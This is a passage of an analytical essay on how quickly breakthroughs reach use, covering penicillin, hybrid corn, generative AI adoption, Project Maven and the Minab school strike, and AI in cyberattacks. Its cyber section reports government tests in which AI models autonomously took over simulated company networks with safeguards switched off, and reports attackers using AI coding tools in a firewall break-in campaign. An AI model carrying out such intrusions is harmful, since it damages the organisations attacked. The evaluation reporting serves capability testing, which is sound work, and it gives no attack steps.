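Money and priority mattered much more after Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States in June 1941. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, report that American firms were making 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, and 117.5 billion a month by June 1944, enough for more than 100,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. Gaynes writes that there was enough for the Allied forces by September 1943, but the official who allocated the drug dated this to D-Day in June 1944, according to Sampat (2022), in *Second World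 War and the direction of medical innovation*.

The firms could build on earlier work. Pfizer had been using another mould to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* explains. Government scientists in Illinois greatly increased the penicillin yield by feeding the mould a cheap waste product of cornstarch manufacture. They also found, on a rotting cantaloupe, a strain that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Company researchers then learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks by pumping in air.

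Gross and Sampat find that firms at first paid for their own development of penicillin, while the US government's research office mainly coordinated the work. The office persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them and helped them get equipment. Other agencies later helped to fund large plants and recruited 20 firms. Government money came later than in the usual account, such as Gaynes's, in which the government took over penicillin production when the US entered the war.

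The same office also backed an attempt to make penicillin synthetically, which gives an unusually close comparison. Both programmes had the same wartime urgency and involved some of the same companies. Chemists promised synthetic penicillin within months, but its structure was harder to work out and copy than they expected, and they did not succeed during the war. Wartime priority made it possible to multiply the output of a process that already worked, but it was not enough to solve the missing chemistry. The government did put more money into plants for natural penicillin, partly because there was already a process to scale up, so the comparison isn't perfect.

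Penicillin production elsewhere was far smaller. French researchers made enough for about 30 patients before the end of the war. A Dutch company under German guard grew the mould in milk bottles. Germany had made penicillin by October 1944, but air raids prevented mass production. These countries had less money and were less safe than the United States, but some also lacked a good strain of the mould or recent information, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of money.

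### Two accounts of how fast people adopt things

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends largely on how users perceive five of its attributes. The table applies these attributes to the two surgical methods.

| Attribute | Meaning | Ether | Carbolic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what it replaces | No pain | Fewer deaths, which many surgeons doubted |
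| Compatibility | Fits users' values, experience and needs | Made existing operations easier | Clashed with common views of infection |
| Complexity | Hard to understand or use | Inhaler and dose needed care | Many steps, each easy to skip |
| Trialability | Users can try it on a small scale | One patient was enough | A fair trial needed many patients |
| Observability | Others can see the results | Immediately | Only later, in death rates |

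Rogers considers relative advantage and compatibility especially important. In one Peruvian village of 200 families, a health worker spent two years urging people to boil their drinking water and persuaded only 11 housewives. The advice was incompatible with local custom, which held that boiled water was for the sick.

A weakness of this approach is that researchers often judge the attributes after they know the outcome. People who have adopted something are likely to call it useful and easy. The table has the same problem, because anyone filling it in knows which method spread faster.

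Farmers in high-yield areas switched faster to hybrid corn, which grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing different strains. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the crop's spread and measured its benefit separately from people's opinions of it. He explained the differences between areas in the speed of adoption and the final level of use "at least in part" by how much farmers gained from switching. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more almost everywhere, but a 20% gain is worth ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50 and only four on land that yields 20.

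Profit also determined when farmers could start planting hybrids, because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each locality and seed companies went first to the largest markets. Parts of Iowa planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Griliches (1960) points out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that it would be unfair to blame southern farmers for this delay. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so much of what looked like slow adoption was a delay in producing suitable seed.

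This is stronger evidence than any single pair of cases, because it covers one technology in 132 farming districts. The main difficulty is that areas with low corn yields also tended to have poor farmers, who might have adopted slowly for other reasons, such as less education. Griliches could partly check this on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where yields were low but farmers were not poor. Adoption was slow there too, which supports the explanation based on profit.

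*Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) describes a similar pattern in Mansfield's study of twelve industrial innovations. Firms adopted an innovation faster if it paid for itself sooner, and more slowly if it cost more relative to their assets. Mansfield's equation fitted the data almost perfectly, but it had six adjustable numbers for only twelve innovations, which makes the close fit less impressive. The profit from a new machine also depends partly on the cost of the old way of working. For example, Stokey describes research on farm tractors, whose price fell most steeply before 1920. Most farmers bought them later, and rising wages from the mid-1930s encouraged this by making horses, which needed more labour, more expensive to use.

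Rogers and Griliches mostly answer different questions. Griliches explains why one region adopted hybrid corn before another, and accepts that education and personality may help explain which farmer in a region went first. But both accounts suggest that adoption depends partly on how easily people can see the gain. Griliches argued that a large gain speeds adoption partly because people notice it sooner. According to Rogers, every farmer in an Iowa survey had first tried hybrid corn on part of the farm, where its yield was easy to compare with that of ordinary corn. Antisepsis could also have brought surgeons a large gain, but that gain was much harder to see.

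### Seven conditions for a short lag

The cases suggest that seven conditions shorten a lag, each mainly by speeding up one or two of its stages: design, production, testing and adoption by users.

1. *The means of production already exist.* Physicists owned X-ray equipment before they knew what it could do, and American firms already grew moulds in bulk. This shortens production.
2. *Few complements must change.* The magnetron improved radar sets that the Royal Navy already used, while factories needed new layouts to get the full benefit of electric motors. With fewer changes to make, users can adopt sooner.
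3. *One determined buyer pays.* American work on the fission bomb grew enormously once Roosevelt approved the full project, and government agencies helped to build penicillin plants. Production gains most from this, though a buyer can also pay for more designers.
4. *Several approaches run in parallel.* In May 1942, American scientists were pursuing five ways to make material for a bomb, so the project could drop the centrifuge without stopping. This protects the design stage from dead ends. It can also slow production, since fear that synthetic penicillin would succeed reportedly made firms hesitate to build plants for the natural kind.
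5. *Tests are quick and clear.* Florey's mice gave an answer overnight, while the large trial of Moderna's vaccine in 2020 took four months. The time saved is in testing.
6. *Users see the benefit.* Surgeons could watch ether work, and farmers could compare two kinds of corn in their own fields. This speeds adoption.
7. *Rules and risk tolerance allow early use.* Doctors used X-rays before anyone understood the dangers, and the American wartime research office tested some treatments on prisoners, which Gross and Sampat note would not be allowed today. This shortens testing, sometimes by moving the harm to patients.

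The best-supported conditions for a short lag are existing means of production and a benefit that users can see. The evidence for both includes comparisons within a single technology, where fewer other factors vary. X-rays reached laboratories years before they reached many towns, and hybrid corn spread fastest where farmers gained most from it. There is also good evidence that lags are longer when complements must change, though much of it comes from the history of factories. A determined buyer clearly speeds production, but synthetic penicillin shows that this works only when the science is advanced enough. The evidence is weakest for parallel approaches and loose rules, because we seldom know how long the same project would have taken without them.

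Several of the conditions tend to occur together. War brings a determined buyer, parallel projects and a tolerance for risk, so we cannot tell from the wartime cases how much each one contributed. Quick, clear tests also help users see the benefit, and people who already own the right equipment usually have fewer other things to change.

About a dozen chosen cases are too few to show exactly how much each condition matters, since seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Many of the cases are also famous because they were fast, and slow cases that met the same conditions are easy to overlook. Rogers describes one from 1601, when an English captain gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while scurvy killed 110 of the 278 men on the other ships by the middle of the voyage. Lemons already existed, sailors only had to drink the juice,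 the result was clear, and the Royal Navy could have been a determined buyer. Yet the Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, 194 years later. Rogers attributes the delay to rival remedies, which had their own supporters, and to the little influence held by the doctor who repeated the test in 1747.

How much time each condition saves also depends on which stage is slowest. Suppose design, production and testing take one year each and adoption takes nine. Halving the production time then saves six months out of twelve years, while halving the adoption time saves four and a half years. If users are eager and adoption takes only one year, but building a factory makes production take nine, halving the production time saves more.

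## How quickly have AI advances reached everyday use?

ChatGPT came out almost five and a half years after the transformer, the method behind today's chatbots. Two and a half years later, half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. Most major technologies have taken decades to spread that far. But people use these tools for only a small part of their work, and the effect on economic output has been small so far.

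### From a method to a product

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) treats the transformer as the breakthrough behind generative AI. Google researchers published this neural network design in June 2017. A transformer converts each word into a long list of numbers and adjusts the list based on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another, but a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which let developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

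| Milestone | Event | Time since June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First working version | Translation system in the original paper | None |
| First practical use | Google's search engine, by October 2019 | 28 months at most |
| First popular chatbot | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months |
| Widespread use (half of Americans aged 18–64) | Second quarter of 2025 | About 8 years |

Few people noticed the first practical use, because the search page looked the same. Developers spent much of the time before ChatGPT making transformers bigger and teaching them to follow instructions. OpenAI's largest language model had 117 million parameters in 2018 and 175 billion in 2020, when the company began selling access to it. If the 2020 model is counted as the breakthrough, the lag to ChatGPT was two and a half years. ChatGPT used a model from a series that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and the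 remaining work was mainly further training for conversation and making a free web page.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, spread faster. OpenAI released the first widely available one to paying customers in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Anthropic offered their own, and people could use some for free. But this was an upgrade to products people already had, much like the move from 3G to 4G. Researchers had also shown in January 2022, 32 months before OpenAI's release, that models solve harder problems when they write out their steps.

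### Algorithms, data and landmark results

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that a lack of data had been the main limit on AI progress. In six landmark results, the key algorithm was about 18 years old on average, while the key dataset was less than three years old. The table adds four later results.

| Result | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of data (years) |
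|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| *Later:* AlphaGo Zero masters Go, 2017 | 11 | No human games |
| *Later:* GPT-3 writes fluent text, 2020 | 3 | 1 |
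| *Later:* AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes, 2020 | 3 | 49 |
| *Later:* ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | Under 1 |

The pattern does not hold up well. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaFold 2 relied on a public archive of protein structures that opened in 1971. The algorithms in the four later cases were five and a half years old on average, which suggests that developers now turn new methods into results sooner.

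The tally depends heavily on how we date each ingredient, though. Wissner-Gross dated Watson's text by its latest update, and the same rule would make AlphaFold's data about two years old. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm by an ancestor from 1989. Similarly, tracing GPT-3 back to the training method that became popular in 1986 would make its algorithm 34 years old. The tally also leaves out computing power, and GPT-3 needed many thousands of times as much as GoogLeNet.

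Wissner-Gross suggested that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years. Language models were passing many professional exams by 2023. But they used an algorithm published after his essay and far more computing power, so his timing was more accurate than his suggestion that only the data was missing.

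### Software agents that came too early

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a developer published an agent called AutoGPT. It gave GPT-4 a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step, fed back the result and repeated the process. AutoGPT became very popular among programmers within weeks, but it often repeated the same steps or lost track of the task.

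Small error rates explain much of this. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes only 36% of tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an unreliable agent into a useful product, even if the program around it stays the same.

AI agents improved over the next two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of software tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. By late 2025 the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 25 minutes. Models released in 2026 can handle much longer tasks.

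Coding agents came into regular use in 2025, about two years after AutoGPT, and used much the same loop. Once the models were good enough, companies could release products within months. By contrast, the hydrogen bomb programmes needed about a year and a half after finding their missing idea, largely because they had to build and test hardware.

Users also handed over more work. The share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months of 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). Better models, users' growing experience or a change in who was using Claude could explain the rise.

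### Driverless cars

Driverless cars took far longer to go from a working demonstration to a service. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for self-driving vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one managed just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. Fifteen years later, in October 2020, Waymo, which grew out of a project Google started in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

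By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so Waymo's share is still well under a tenth of one percent. The same month, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after several of its cars had entered a construction closure in California, but its cars kept running on city streets.

The desert courses had no pedestrians and little traffic. A taxi also has to cope with rare events, and showing that it can takes many miles. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than average. Waymo's fleet had driven about 270 million miles by June 2026.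 Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them comes sooner. A chatbot's first users needed no comparable proof, because most of its mistakes did little harm.

### How many people use AI?

Recent American surveys give figures from 16% to 78%, mainly because they count different things.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks roughly 5,000 adults each quarter whether they use generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) breaks down the same survey by job and task. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about chatbots, while the polling firm Gallup asked employees how often they use any AI (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

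Other surveys ask businesses about their use of AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the Census Bureau's latest figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares it with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which gives more weight to firms with more employees.

| Survey | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
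| Real-Time Population Survey, spring 2026 | Adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Workers | Chatbots for work tasks | 38% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | Any AI at work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | Any AI at work, daily | 16% |
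| Census Bureau, December 2026 | Businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Workers, by employer | Employer uses AI | 78% |

Firm size accounts for much of the gap between the two business surveys. Allen notes that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about 27% of workers. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, one has 1,000 staff and the other 99 have ten each. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but 59% of workers have an employer that does. Actual large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison (2026) charts the Census data by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff were using AI in October 2026.

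Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Asking about any business function more than doubled the reported share in manufacturing, from under 5% to about 12%. Combining the old and new figures in one series therefore overstates the growth in adoption. Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 25% a year later.

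The household survey is a better guide to growth because its question has stayed the same. The share of adults using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Appel and colleagues point out that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two, and that personal computers took 20 years from their mass-market launch to reach most American homes. But anyone who already has a phone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a computer was a large expense in 1985.

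Uptake also varies between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, but that the share is probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Why uptake can be fast and the effect slow

Hours of use are more informative than counts of users, which give the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who relies on it all day. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but that it assisted only 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2%. The time saved is a little over two hours per user in a 40-hour week, or about 53 minutes averaged over all workers.

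Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily increase output. If a lawyer drafts a contract in one hour instead of two but the other side still takes a week to reply, the deal closes at about the same time. The reported savings are also workers' own estimates, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The study used tools from early 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones.

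Experiments on single tasks have found large gains. Baily and colleagues cite a 14% rise in productivity among call-centre workers and a test in which programmers finished their tasks 56% faster. Gains this large may still barely show in national figures if people do only a few percent of their work with AI.

Company surveys are consistent with this. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes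 that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

Small effects after four years are weak evidence of how large the effects will eventually be. Electric motors brought factories only small gains for decades before larger ones came.

### Coding tools and medical AI

The lag between an AI advance and its everyday use differs greatly between kinds of work. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI coding assistants came into widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to reach widespread use, while regulators approve them, hospitals fit them into their routines and doctors learn to use them.

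These figures are measured from different starting points, a product's release and a research result. For coding tools the two were close together. The software company GitHub began testing a product based on OpenAI's code-writing model in June 2021, and OpenAI described the model in a paper that July. The contrast with medicine is therefore probably real.

Differences between jobs support the same conclusion. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports that 87% of computer research scientists use AI at work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses. Much of a nurse's work is physical, which a chatbot can't do. Medical secretaries are a more revealing example because they mostly handle text and records. Common measures of what AI can do predict that 61% of them would use it, but only about 17% do. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors may explain part of the gap.

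Some experts expect firms to close such gaps quickly once they see competitors gaining, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is.

### Capability overhang

The gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for is called a *capability overhang*. If it is large, AI could have a much larger effect without further progress in the models. The gap is hard to measure because both what models can do and what people use them for are uncertain.

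One way is to compare predicted with actual use in each occupation, as with the medical secretaries. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used predictions and found that they explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Use sometimes exceeded the predictions. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share. Actual use can't exceed what AI is able to do, so the predictions must have missed things that AI can do in laundries. Some of the predictions also date from before ChatGPT.

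Another way is to compare people who do the same work. Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no more than 70% used it for any single task. For example, about 61% of those who prepare research reports used AI for them. If the others prepare similar reports, many of them could probably use it too. This method doesn't require a forecast of what AI can do, but it misses any use that nobody has discovered yet. Records of chatbot conversations can't replace the survey because they don't cover non-users.

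A third approach compares models' test results with the work people give them. This can overstate the overhang, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. A better test would be to give AI and training to a random group of workers, then compare their output with that of colleagues who worked as before.

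Judging by time saved, the overhang appears to have grown. If the length of software tasks that agents could complete doubled every seven months, it increased about eightfold between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours saved divided by the share of workers using AI each week barely changed, going from 5.7% to 5.6%. But recent adopters may use AI less than the early enthusiasts, which would lower the average, and most people's work is not software. Following the same workers over time would show whether experienced users are saving more.

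## How quickly have AI advances reached military and cyber use?

The US military deployed AI within eight months of starting its best-known AI project, but took about five years to make the software useful in a war. Chatbots reached military staff about three years after ChatGPT came out, though little is public about how staff use them. Attackers now try to exploit some newly found software flaws within hours, but most of these attempts fail.

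### Project Maven

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on April 26, 2017. Its first task, according to the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), was to help analysts cope with drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The project relied on a breakthrough from more than four years earlier, when a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in an October 2012 contest for recognising objects in photographs.

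By 2017 the method was cheap to apply. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes how a Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared, and this helped persuade Work.

The first battlefield deployment came that December, after six months of research, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The special operators who received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong. An early Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article had reported strong praise from military users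 and called the project's success "frankly incredible". The praise may have come from other units, but outsiders could not check it at the time.

| Event | Months since AlexNet | Months since Maven began |
|---|---|---|
| First field use, Somalia, December 2017 | 62 | 8 |
| Frequent target information for Ukraine, May 2022 | 115 | 61 |
| NATO buys its own version, spring 2025 | about 150 | about 96 |
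| War on Iran, February 2026 | 160 | 106 |

Between Maven's use in Somalia and the war in Ukraine, Palantir built a platform that showed Maven's detections alongside other data, developers trained models on satellite images, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began practising with the system in 2020. On some days in 2022 the corps gave Ukraine 70 possible targets, and its daily record was 267.

Maven also depended on suppliers that could leave. Google's staff protested the project in 2018, and Google did not renew its contract. Another company maintained Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

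Maven was first used in the field 62 months after the breakthrough, compared with a median of 94 months for the nine earlier weapons. But the first version did so little that the 115 months to use in Ukraine may better reflect how long the breakthrough took to matter in war.

### The Minab school strike

Maven reportedly supported the American attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek in November 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate does not measure how carefully people checked each target, because many teams could work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the attack.

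On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its title overstates them, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no conclusion.

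Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

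These statements are compatible, because a person can approve a target that software recommended on the basis of an old photograph. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark, which was not about Minab, shows why human approval is a poor measure of how much people rely on a system. If the data were years out of date, a more accurate image model could have made the same mistake.

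The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and its findings could settle some of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a later CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

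### Chatbots and the 30-day target

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. In a January 9 memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the site one of seven priority projects. He planned to give all three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level. Under the memo, the department's AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose future models.

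Meeting the 30-day target would be a large change. Microsoft took 18 months to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Microsoft must have started work before GPT-4's public release, because the service opened in May 2024, 14 months after it, so the fair comparison with the target is 14 months. Forecast International also notes that this was the department's third such strategy in about four years, and there are no public figures on how often the department has met the new target.

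Hegseth accepted more risk in return for speed, judging in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and he gave officials who refuse the AI office's data requests seven days to justify the refusal.

Even a model that arrives in 30 days may take much longer to change how the military works. The memo calls for commanders to redesign their procedures as if AI had been available from the start. Similarly, factory owners could install electric motors faster than they could reorganise their factories around them. For drones, some of this reorganisation is only beginning. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and that an internal memo sets a target of October 1, 2027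 for it to start operating.

Language models took longer than image recognition to reach armed forces if the count starts with the transformer, but less time if it starts with ChatGPT's release. Their reported use in the Iran war came 104 months after the transformer (June 2017) and 39 months after ChatGPT, while image recognition took 62 months to get from AlexNet to use in Somalia. By the time language models arrived, Maven had already connected the data and trained the users, an advantage the first image models lacked. The 104 months is an upper limit, since forces may have used language models in secret earlier.

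Chatbots have clearly reached military staff quickly, but it is less clear whether commanders trust them with important decisions. Annett and Giordano argue in *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that the planned spread of models such as Grok across classified and unclassified networks changes who holds decision-making authority. That would be true if officers acted on the models' advice, but a login doesn't show whether someone used a model to plan an operation or edit an email. The memo requires the AI office to measure both usage and effect on missions. If the department published the data on missions, it would help show whether commanders rely on the models for important decisions.

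### What models can do in simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take one over from start to finish without help. The table shows which models succeeded in 2026.

| Network | Defences | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, first in April | 6 of 10 attempts (later version) |
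| The Last Ones | Small and undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no active defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December | Every completed run |

The models went from a first success on a small, undefended network to reliable success on a hardened one in about eight months. AISI did not deliberately plant a way into Zero Energy, its hardest network. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke it, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra did, at a median cost of $168.

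Other testing also found a sharp rise in ability, though with clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 30% on medium-difficulty challenges, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Each of these successes is closer to a first working version than to a first practical use. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary customers can do, and a setup error gave the models extra access to Zero Energy. A real company may also have staff who notice an intruder and respond. Criminals could avoid a supplier's safeguards by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and it later measured a smaller gap. It warns that the gap doesn't predict when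 open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

### PHP2Shell: many attacks, few known break-ins

Real attacks have been less dramatic than the tests. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, and the flaws potentially affected more than 22 million systems on the internet.

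| Date in October 2026 | Days from the fixes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | −4 | First attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 | 0 | Fixes released, and tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes |
| 22 | 1 | Millions of attempts, with none known to have worked |
| 23–24 | 2–3 | Most of the 24 known firewall break-ins |
| 26 | 5 | Reports of success against a researcher's decoy servers |
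| 29 | 8 | Reports of the firewall break-ins |

The first attack came before disclosure. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to four days before the fixes. The first known break-ins came two or three days after them.

Germany's cybersecurity agency had planned for "a much faster track of the attackers", its vice-president said (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). One security company built a working attack in less than a day, but attackers mostly had to adapt theirs to each kind of target, because servers are set up differently and an attack that works on one may fail on the next.

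The firewall campaign took that extra effort. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) reports that the security firm Dream traced it to a suspected Chinese group that drew up a list of 240 firewalls and broke into 24. Two of them appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. The group had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but the published evidence does not show how much time these tools saved. Another firm counted at least six successful attacks. At the end of October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that the attacks had not compromised any website built with the publishing software WordPress.

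Attackers had also moved quickly in July, when WordPress fixed a critical flaw. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records attempts to exploit it that same evening. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* describes "mass exploitation" within 48 hours, but its figures come from the company's decoys, which measure attempts, not damage to real sites.

Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was justified. The small number of known PHP break-ins does not settle the question. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and administrators around the world rushed to install the fixes. Attackers might have had more success if the response had been slower. The early reports were also incomplete. On October 26, SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that it knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation,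 although most of the firewall break-ins had happened two or three days earlier.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic reported that month that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

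The number of exploited flaws can grow even if their share of the total stays steady. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with fewer than 700 in the previous year's smaller total. The share for 2026 could also still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws, but someone still has to repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. In a critical review reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The final share should be higher, because some of the others were probably recent and some fixes may not have reached the ledger.

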